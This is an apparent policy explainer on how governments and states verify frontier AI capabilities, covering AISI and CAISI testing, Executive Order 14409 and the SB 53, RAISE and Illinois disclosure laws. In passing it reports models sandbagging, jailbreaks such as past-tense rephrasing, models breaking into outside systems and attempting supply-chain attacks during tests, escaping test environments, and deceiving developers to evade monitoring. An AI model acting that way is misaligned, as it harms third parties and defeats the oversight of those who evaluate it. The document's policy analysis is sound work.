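# The role of public policy in verifying AI capabilities and building public trust

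## What there is to check and who can check it

In capability verification, someone other than the company that built an artificial intelligence (AI) model checks what the model can and cannot do. Public debate mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on vast amounts of text, images and other data. The same model can then write software, answer scientific questions or carry out long tasks on a computer by itself. Laws often define frontier models by the amount of computing power used to train them, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts any model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

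### Three kinds of claim

A developer that releases a model asks outsiders to believe that the model can do certain things and not others, that its safeguards work, and that the company follows its own rules. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. A company might carefully measure its model's hacking skill and then release it with filters that any determined user could bypass.

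Some claims about capability are easy to check. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with proofs that a computer can verify. Taylor (2026) points out in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that anyone can download and confirm the proofs in minutes. But the proofs show only what the model did on those problems, and members of the public had no way to find out whether the same model could help someone design a pathogen. Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI safety work in 2023 and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, calls the widening gap between what systems can do and what outsiders can check "verification asymmetry".

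Capabilities are hardest to check in models that companies use only internally. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those available to the public. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist or what they can do. Even with the legal power to demand information, a regulator must already know whom to ask.

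Safeguards are measures that keep a model's abilities from doing harm, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its users. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The public could learn that the safeguards existed but not how well they worked, since a full account would also show people how to break them. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of the chemical, biological and nuclear threats they plan for, for the same reason. Outsiders can still try to trick a released model, but a failed attempt is weak evidence that its safeguards work. Researchers got past some models' safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense, and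 a tester who had not thought of that would have reported that the safeguard held. Giving testers privileged access helps. It allowed two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to find safety problems before release, which developers then fixed.

The remaining claim is that developers follow their own safety rules. Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a set of written rules for finding, judging and reducing severe risks from their models. An older set of promises shows how hard it is to establish whether companies do what they say. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023) set out eight voluntary commitments, which 16 companies eventually signed. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned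 these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence on each. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On the commitment about securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero in that study means that the search found no public document sufficient to show compliance, not that the company broke its promise. Companies have good reason to keep quiet about how they guard their weights, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company that discloses nothing is careful or careless.

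### Why the gap persists

Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose and how their models did on internal tests, but they keep much of this private. Bengio and colleagues accept that some of the reasons are legitimate, such as protecting intellectual property and security. They add that secrecy can also hide bad practice, including the use of copyrighted data without permission. Independent scientists cannot rebuild a frontier model to check, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

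Governments are not much better placed to check AI capabilities. The US government often paid for the development of earlier technologies and so knew what was going on. But information about frontier AI capabilities is "siloed in private companies", according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Outsiders who get access usually get it on the developer's terms. Brundage and colleagues describe individually negotiated contracts, rarely open to public view, that let the developer substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish.

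Researchers disagree about how far more openness would close the gap. CSET wants companies to publish enough supporting evidence, including from tests and forecasting exercises, for outside experts to judge whether they are keeping to their frameworks. Brundage and colleagues also favour more disclosure but think it cannot be enough, because many of the details that matter should stay confidential and take expertise to interpret. Both approaches require someone outside the company who can interpret the evidence, but they differ over how much of it everyone else should see.

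Policymakers cannot simply wait for the gap to close, because holding out for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. But if they act on thin evidence, they may entrench rules that do not work. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma."

### The instruments

An evaluation is a structured test of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. It may be a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a score, or red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and adapt their attacks to the system. Success is stronger evidence than failure. A model that carries out a break-in under test conditions is capable of one, but if it fails, the testers may have prompted it badly, or the model may have performed below its ability, which researchers have observed in experiments and call "sandbagging". Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risk does not show the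 risk to be low, especially when the testers had little time or access.

An audit is an outside examination of a developer's claims, systems and practices against a standard, using non-public information. Auditors may read internal records and interview staff, so they can examine conduct that no test of a model covers, such as who approved a release and on what evidence. Their conclusions are only as good as that access. Developers also change their systems constantly, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that a finding can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They also say that no one can yet conduct an audit deep enough to rule out serious deception by the company.

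A standard states in writing what counts as good enough. Without one, an evaluator can report a score but cannot call it a pass. Since 1995, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run a scheme that checks cryptographic products against a published federal standard, and Taylor credits it with creating a market for trustworthy products. Makers of other safety-critical systems often have to meet a numerical threshold for reliability, but computer scientists cannot yet give robust assurances of that kind about how a frontier AI model will behave. Having a standard does not show that anyone meets it, and a company that fully complies can still be unsafe if the standard measures the wrong thing.

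Licensing adds the power to refuse, because nobody may build or release a model without prior government permission. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the US Congress in December 2026, would create such a rule for the release of advanced models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). A licence shows that an official made a decision and can be held accountable for it. It produces no new knowledge about the model, so the official still depends on evaluations and audits. A rule that applies only at release also does not cover a model that the company keeps for its own use.

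An incident report notifies the government that a model caused or nearly caused serious harm, or escaped control. Reports provide information that no advance test can, because they describe what happened in the world. They can show how often incidents happen only if companies notice and disclose them, and companies may not notice. In 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and contained an intrusion by a system running OpenAI's models five days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing, according to Taylor.

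### Trust and trustworthiness

Politicians often give public trust as a reason for checking AI, and the word can refer to either trust or trustworthiness. Trust is a person's attitude towards a system or an institution, and trustworthiness is the property that would justify that attitude. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) treats trustworthiness as one of several influences on trust, and notes that people sometimes distrust what deserves trust and trust what does not. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in a Reith lecture on the University of Cambridge website, asks what evidence people need to place trust well. She does not think checking can remove the need for trust, because only proof would do that and all other guarantees are incomplete.

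A policy can therefore raise public trust without making AI safer, or the reverse. A public pledge may reassure people even if the company changes nothing, and Wang and colleagues caution that a company's commitment can give the illusion of significant action. When a government tester confidentially reports a flaw and the developer fixes it, the model is safer, but the public has no reason to trust it more because it hasn't heard about the fix.

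It also matters whom people trust, and for what. A person may rely on a chatbot's answers while thinking poorly of the company that sells it and worse of the agency that oversees it. *Conditional Values* (2026) therefore treats these attitudes separately. It cites Busuioc and Maggetti (2026) for the view that governments should seek calibrated trust, which rises and falls with what an institution has shown it deserves, rather than simply as much trust as possible.

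The public probably cannot judge how much to trust AI without help. *The Sanction of Authority* (2021) argues that most people are subject to AI instead of choosing it, often without knowing, so companies don't lose sales when people distrust it. The paper concludes that only a system of regulation could give the public grounds for trust. Its premise is weaker now, because leading AI systems have at least 700 million weekly users, according to Bengio and colleagues, and those people can change products. But they still cannot inspect the systems, so in choosing another they must rely on the companies' own accounts and scattered outside tests.

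### How governments came to this work

In July 2023 the White House secured commitments from AI companies, which it called "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (PBS) observed that they did not settle who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. That November, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit and commissioned an international scientific report on the risks. At about the same time, Britain and the United States set up the first state testing institutes, the forerunners of today's AISI and CAISI. Taylor recalls that the American team had neither the money nor the access to work inside the leading companies. Federal policy changed in January 2025, when President Trump, having revoked his predecessor's executive order on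 AI safety, signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It told officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and undo whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. Federal interest returned as models became skilled at hacking. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provided for voluntary government access to the models most capable of hacking. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, called this the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release. Disclosures over the summer revealed that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In September six companies signed a joint commitment to internal controls and independent audits, which Duball,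 in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described as a continuation of self-regulation. By early December they had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, though Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, noted that the auditors had no deadline for finishing.

Five views of what government should do next have taken shape:

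- Government agencies should test models before release by agreement with the developers, without a power to forbid release.
- The law should first make developers disclose their safety frameworks and report incidents, the approach that the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds in the statutes of California, New York and Illinois.
- Government should license private bodies, known as independent verification organisations, to assess developers, an arrangement on which Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies.
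- Government should set binding safety standards and send its own examiners into the companies, as the draft SAFE AI Act would do.
- Government should oversee what people and organisations do with AI, in settings such as medicine or lending, and leave the models themselves alone.

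## The case for voluntary testing by government agencies

Governments know things about cyberattacks and weapons that AI companies do not, and much of that knowledge is secret. To judge whether a model would help a hostile state break into a power grid, a tester needs to know what that state can already do, and the people who know this work mostly for intelligence agencies. Supporters of voluntary testing therefore want governments to test frontier models themselves, under agreements that developers have no legal duty to enter and that give governments no power to stop a release.

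One argument for voluntary testing agreements is that the parties can rewrite them when the technology changes, while a legislature may take years to amend a statute. Britain's AI Security Institute found that, on one narrow set of hacking tasks, the length of task models could finish by themselves was doubling every few months. It also found that models solved harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power. If a law had fixed the test procedure and computing allowance two years ago, the tests could by now be understating what models can do.

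Supporters can also argue that voluntary agreements encourage developers to be candid. A developer that decides for itself whether to release a model has less to fear from a bad result, so it can show testers more. The most useful thing to share is a version of the model with the safeguards removed, which is also the version the developer has most reason to guard. Companies would have an incentive to share less under a licensing law, but whether they would is a guess.

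The Trump administration is the most powerful holder of this view. In the opening section of Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register), the president credits America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support voluntary testing at least enough to have signed testing agreements. That does not make them opponents of legislation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the six companies that joined the White House accord in September accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn their promises into law. Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

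### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its job is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it tests leading models before and after release. In mid-2026 it listed more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in annual funding and priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing. In October the government added £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

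The institute recruits from both the intelligence services and the companies it tests. Adam Beaumont, its director in late 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Jade Leung once led the governance team at OpenAI. She became the institute's vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

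AISI's early access to models depends on the companies' consent. The British government has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Cohere that include commitments to work with the institute, and Microsoft agreed a partnership in May 2026. By the end of 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models. Beaumont (2025) wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that developers keep cooperating because the tests are rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real-world risk. He was praising his own organisation, but companies do benefit in practice. Work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new "universal jailbreaks", which are ways to bypass a model's safeguards that work across many different requests.

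The institute publishes more than might be expected of a body that relies on goodwill. In December 2025 it issued its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of testing. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the subjects as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. AISI also reports on models by name. In spring 2026 it announced that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish. In September it reported that another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people later install) more often in simulations than the company's earlier models had. AISI can evidently publish results that companies would not welcome and still keep its agreements.

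Government testing also creates risks. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents run by AISI took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack, and on 1 October described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. AISI deserves credit for its openness, but the case for state testing assumes that governments can run dangerous models safely, which AISI did not do in this evaluation.

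### CAISI and its agreements

The American counterpart, CAISI, sits within NIST at the Department of Commerce. Its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for publishing the test results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

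On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had by then renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes several features that bear directly on the case for voluntary testing:

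- Developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. A model that refuses to write an attack reveals little about whether it could write one, so testers who want to measure capability need a version that will try.
- The agreements allow testing in classified environments, where officials can compare a model's abilities with secret knowledge of threats.
- Evaluators from across government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from different agencies that CAISI convenes.
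- CAISI drafted the terms to be flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by that date, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The count is good evidence that companies will hand over models without a legal requirement, but weaker evidence about the quality of the tests, because it does not show how long each one lasted or what changed as a result.

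CAISI does this work with much less money than AISI. NIST's fiscal 2026 budget included $10 million for the centre, according to *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026). The two bodies share some of the work. In July 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it was worse at hacking than the leading American closed models.

### Executive Order 14409

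The agreements were already in place when Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The White House had dropped an earlier draft on 21 May. The signed order deals mainly with cyber defence. Section 3, which contains its testing provisions, puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge and gives NIST, CAISI's parent, only a consulting role.

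Section 3(a) requires a classified benchmarking process to measure how good models are at hacking, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official both sets the standard and applies it. Because the order uses measured ability instead of computing power, it could catch a cheaply trained model that is good at hacking. But nobody can know whether a model is covered until someone has tested it.

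Section 3(b) calls for the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. Because 30 days is the maximum, a company could offer only five. The period ends when the model is released to the partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, and the public may get it later.

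This sequence is meant to let defenders use a model to find software flaws before attackers get access to it. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate, and it creates a clearinghouse for finding and patching flaws. The Federation of American Scientists accepts the defensive aim but points out that the order contains no criteria for who counts as a trusted partner, and wants NIST to publish some.

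Access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Companies have reason to care about these conditions because gathering sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems would create a target for attackers, as the Congressional Research Service warns. But under section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a developer seeking a legal remedy for a leak would have to find it in a contract or another law.

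Supporters of voluntary testing value section 3(c) most, because it provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI models. The clause governs only how officials may read section 3, and it does not stop Congress from creating a licence. Section 5 also preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws, and within two weeks one of those powers had been used to take two models off the market.

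### The August framework

On 3 August a White House official said that the administration had finalised its voluntary tests. The tests measure the hacking capabilities of the most advanced American models, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). The official did not explain how the government would report results or which metrics it would use. The Yeshiva World's *AI Oversight* (2026), also relying on a White House official, adds that the tests check whether a model can identify vulnerabilities and penetrate external networks. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

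More is known about which companies are involved than about the terms. Rozen reported that the White House had invited Anthropic to a meeting about the tests on 4 August, and cited a report in The Information that it had also invited OpenAI and Google. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had visited the previous week to discuss the tests and his company's upcoming models. These reports show that the companies were talking to the government, but not that any of them had submitted a model under the new framework.

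The September accord did not settle the matter either, since none of the four layers of control Mascellino describes requires a government test. The layers are the company's own safeguards and monitoring, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. In December the companies agreed dates with a White House task force chaired by the director of national intelligence. Stan reported that each company is to announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December and to have its own minimum internal standards for them in place by 31 January 2027.

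### When a company declines

The order does not penalize companies that refuse to take part. The Congressional Research Service identifies this as a possible gap in coverage, along with two others: the criteria for covered models may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

In June 2026 the White House publicly urged Meta to submit its latest models for government review, as OpenAI, Google and others were already doing (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). Critics can point out that public pressure was the only tool the scheme offered. Defenders can reply that most of the leading American developers were taking part without legal compulsion, which is more than many regulators achieve in their first years.

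Refusal does not always prevent testing, because some developers publish their models' weights, and government testers can download these like anyone else. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro this way and found that they performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But testing after release comes too late to fix the model, because a developer cannot recall weights that other people have copied.

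Defenders also argue that companies have strong reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that technology companies were pitching ideas to keep federal contracts flowing, while lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". A company that sells to the government may lose business if it refuses a test. This incentive is weakest for developers with no federal business.

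The government already has powers that back up these incentives. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic disabled its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department had used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to them, according to Kahn (2026) in Fortune. The ban applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut off every customer to be sure of complying, and called the government's action unprecedented.

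For defenders, this shows that the country does not need a licensing law to stop a model that alarms its security officials. But the episode also weakens their case. They argue that developers will be candid because developers decide about release, and here the government in effect decided. A company that now hands over a model with its safeguards removed must consider that a striking result could prompt another suspension. By late July, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, listed whether the scheme was truly voluntary among the open questions. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress look at how the Anthropic suspension affects companies' compliance with the order. Fear of a ban might make companies less candid, or it might push them to cooperate early. Export controls are also cruder than a licence. The Commerce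 Department was concerned with foreign nationals, but American customers lost access too.

The order also misses models that a company keeps for its own use, because it ties government access to a planned release. A check timed to release might have come too late to prevent the summer's break-ins, which happened during testing. CAISI's agreements do better on this point, since the centre has already evaluated models that remained unreleased, but it still depends on developers being willing to submit them.

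### Why the order covers only hacking

Focusing on cyber capability makes sense given the order's purpose. The NSA knows more about hacking than about most other dangers from AI. Results are comparatively easy to score, because an attempted break-in either works or fails. Most importantly, early warning is immediately useful. If a model can find a flaw in a bank's software, the bank can patch it before the model goes on sale. There is no comparably quick fix when testing shows that a model can help design a pathogen.

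The Congressional Research Service describes the order as part of a wider shift from AI safety, such as making models act in line with human values, to AI security, such as defending against cyberattacks. A drawback is that the order sets up no process for checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A model could be dangerous in biology but fall outside the definition of a covered frontier model because it is mediocre at hacking.

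Defenders can reply that the order was never meant to cover every risk. CAISI's agreements extend to national security capabilities and risks in general, and the September accord calls for companies to monitor biological and chemical dangers themselves. AISI shows that voluntary testing can be much broader, since its research covers cyber misuse, safeguards, attempts by AI systems to evade control, and influence on people's views. Voluntary testing therefore doesn't have to be as narrow as the Trump administration chose to make it in the order.

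Even within cyber security, a benchmark of hacking skill measures only what a model can do when someone asks it to attack. In the incidents of 2026, models attacked real systems that nobody had meant them to touch. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in how likely they are to do that. AISI tried to measure this tendency directly in simulations with GPT-6 Astra, but the order does not call for anything similar.

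The institute does not claim that its broader approach is enough. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, at the end of November. AISI's assessment was that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham wants a G20 agreement on AI in 2027. Supporters of voluntary testing can fairly say that he knows about these limitations because his government built a body able to find them. But AISI's agreements only allow it to find dangers and do not give it the authority to act on them.

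## The case for making companies disclose first

AI developers can withdraw from voluntary government testing and rewrite the safety frameworks they have published. Supporters of disclosure laws want to make some of these voluntary commitments legally binding. The laws they favour would require developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, report serious incidents to the government, and let employees raise concerns without punishment. Supporters argue that lawmakers can write firmer rules later, when they know more about which precautions work.

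### The evidence dilemma

Disclosing first is meant to address the evidence dilemma, in which lawmakers risk acting too early or too late. A legislature that requires safety tests today has to choose the tests, the pass marks and the models they apply to. Companies then hire staff and build procedures around those choices, and the rules may stay in force after researchers have found better methods. The dangers of waiting have also begun to appear. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published on 10 November, points out that in the year after California passed its disclosure law, models exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without authorisation.

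A mistake in a disclosure law does less damage than a mistake in a law that requires specific safeguards. Companies waste some time writing a useless report, but if they have to install a useless safeguard, they may do so instead of installing a better one. The American Enterprise Institute also wants lawmakers to start with mandatory transparency, because detailed rules cannot keep up with AI.

But a report about a danger protects nobody until someone acts on it. Requiring companies to disclose first works only if lawmakers get the evidence and respond to it before a disaster.

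Even a disclosure law has to define in advance which models it covers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A more efficient developer could build an equally capable model while staying under that threshold. Legislators acknowledged in the statute that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks that require another law.

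### How California came to "trust but verify"

California turned to disclosure after a stricter bill failed. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most powerful models test them for safety, undergo annual outside audits and keep the ability to shut them down promptly, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for recommendations. The group's *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, set out principles "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify.'" Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, then wrote SB 53 to put the group's recommendations into law, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that few state bills had dealt with potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and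 that this was the first to become law.

In Singer and colleagues' account, the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, because companies hold much of the technical expertise. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims about the risks and how well the precautions work. Some contributors to the Carnegie report have since joined organisations that the law affects. One writer is at Anthropic, another is at the California office that receives incident reports, and a member of the advisory group is at OpenAI.

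Another advantage of disclosure laws is that legislatures pass them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding proposals had failed while modest ones that matched industry practice had become law. In Illinois a disclosure bill passed almost unanimously, with Republican votes, although President Trump opposed state laws of this kind. Fortune (2026) reported that the bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed his threat. Supporters can argue that a modest law in force does more good than a strict one that a governor vetoes. Critics can reply that a law that copies what companies already do may not change much.

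### The three state laws compared

New York and Illinois followed California. In 2026 New York repealed the first version of its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and replaced it with the current text. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes the California and New York laws as having "substantially identical text", which is true of most definitions and of the framework requirement but not of deadlines or penalties. The Illinois bill, SB 315, follows the same pattern and adds an outside audit, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, published while the bill awaited the governor's signature.

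| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Largely the same |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Largely the same |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow it, review it yearly, and explain material changes within 30 days | Same | Closely similar |
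| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe one occurred | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Up to $3 million for later violations |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel | None in the act | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel |
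| Filings on ownership | No | Every two years | Yes |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required |

All three laws are about catastrophic risk, which California and New York define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A chatbot that harms thousands of people by giving them bad medical advice falls outside the definition.

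A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a capability dangerous, the precautions it then takes, its use of outside assessors and the security of its unreleased model weights. A California framework must describe how the company "approaches" each subject, while a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" it. New York's wording should give its attorney general a better argument against a vague framework. No court has considered the point yet, because the New York act does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

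When a developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report. Every frontier developer has to give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Only large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. Because the revenue test is based on the previous year's sales, a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few customers could train a frontier model and have to publish only the basic facts.

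California and New York also require some information about models that companies use only internally. Every three months, large developers must send the state a confidential summary of "any assessment" they have made of catastrophic risk from that use, so a company that assesses little will have little to report. Developers in California can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, but those in New York need the state's agreement. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that the reports' contents may be hard to verify and suggests that outside evaluators could help.

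### Which incidents count

Supporters of disclosure expect incident reports to provide much of the evidence for future rules, so the definition of an incident matters a great deal. SB 53 and the RAISE Act list four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
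- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the last covers events in which nobody has yet been harmed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that a clause like this one decides whether a company has to report such an event at all. If a model broke into another company's network and injured no one, its developer would usually have to report the break-in only if the model had also deceived the developer. Many of the break-ins of summer 2026 may therefore have fallen outside the definition, although lawmakers would want to study such warnings.

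Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the definition by limiting some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, made companies' assessments of their internal models confidential and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

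### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell the government things that a company leaves out of its reports. But most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. CSET cites an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies made this complaint. A disclosure law partly solves the problem, because once a company has a legal duty to follow its own framework, an employee who reports a breach of it is reporting illegal conduct.

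SB 53 bars developers from punishing covered employees who take such a report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. It also protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. Large developers must provide a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and an employee who wins a lawsuit can recover legal fees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported criticism that late amendments had left too few people eligible. The loss of coverage for contractors matters if a company hires outsiders to test its models, since they may be the first to see a problem. CSET would go further than any of the three states by adding a secure line to a federal body and perhaps payments to compensate whistleblowers for damage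 to their careers.

### What a year of SB 53 has produced

Legislators wrote in SB 53 that the major AI developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them gave consistent or sufficient information. The law made the frameworks binding. A large developer that ignores its framework now risks a penalty, and one that materially changes it has to publish the new version with a justification. The requirement to publish changes addresses a practice that concerned researchers, and *Silent Revision* (2026) measures undisclosed changes to developers' frameworks.

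The record on incidents is much harder to judge. Companies send their reports to the California Office of Emergency Services, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published in November, cited dozens of recent cases in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, but it gave no count of reports under SB 53 or of enforcement actions. The public therefore cannot tell whether companies reported those cases to the state, or whether they had to. New York's office will publish anonymised totals, but its first report is not due until January 2028.

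Enforcement depends on the state attorney general having staff who understand the technology. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. The new staff would work on a group of new AI laws, not only SB 53.

Singer and colleagues regard the law as a critical first step but say California still needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models, a way to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of developing better AI. The first two points are serious criticisms of a law based on "trust but verify" because they concern verification. California also has to decide how much detail a framework must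 contain and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

Newsom had already begun moving beyond disclosure. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that in September, amid alarm over models that had gone rogue, he ordered state agencies to draw up safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. The resulting recommendations in November included state safety standards, mandatory outside checks, wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

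Supporters of disclosure can argue that their plan is working, since a light law came first and firmer proposals followed within about a year. But it is unclear how much SB 53 contributed. The companies and the organisations they had harmed announced much of what the public knows about the summer's incidents, and they might have done so without the law.

### When companies write their own rules
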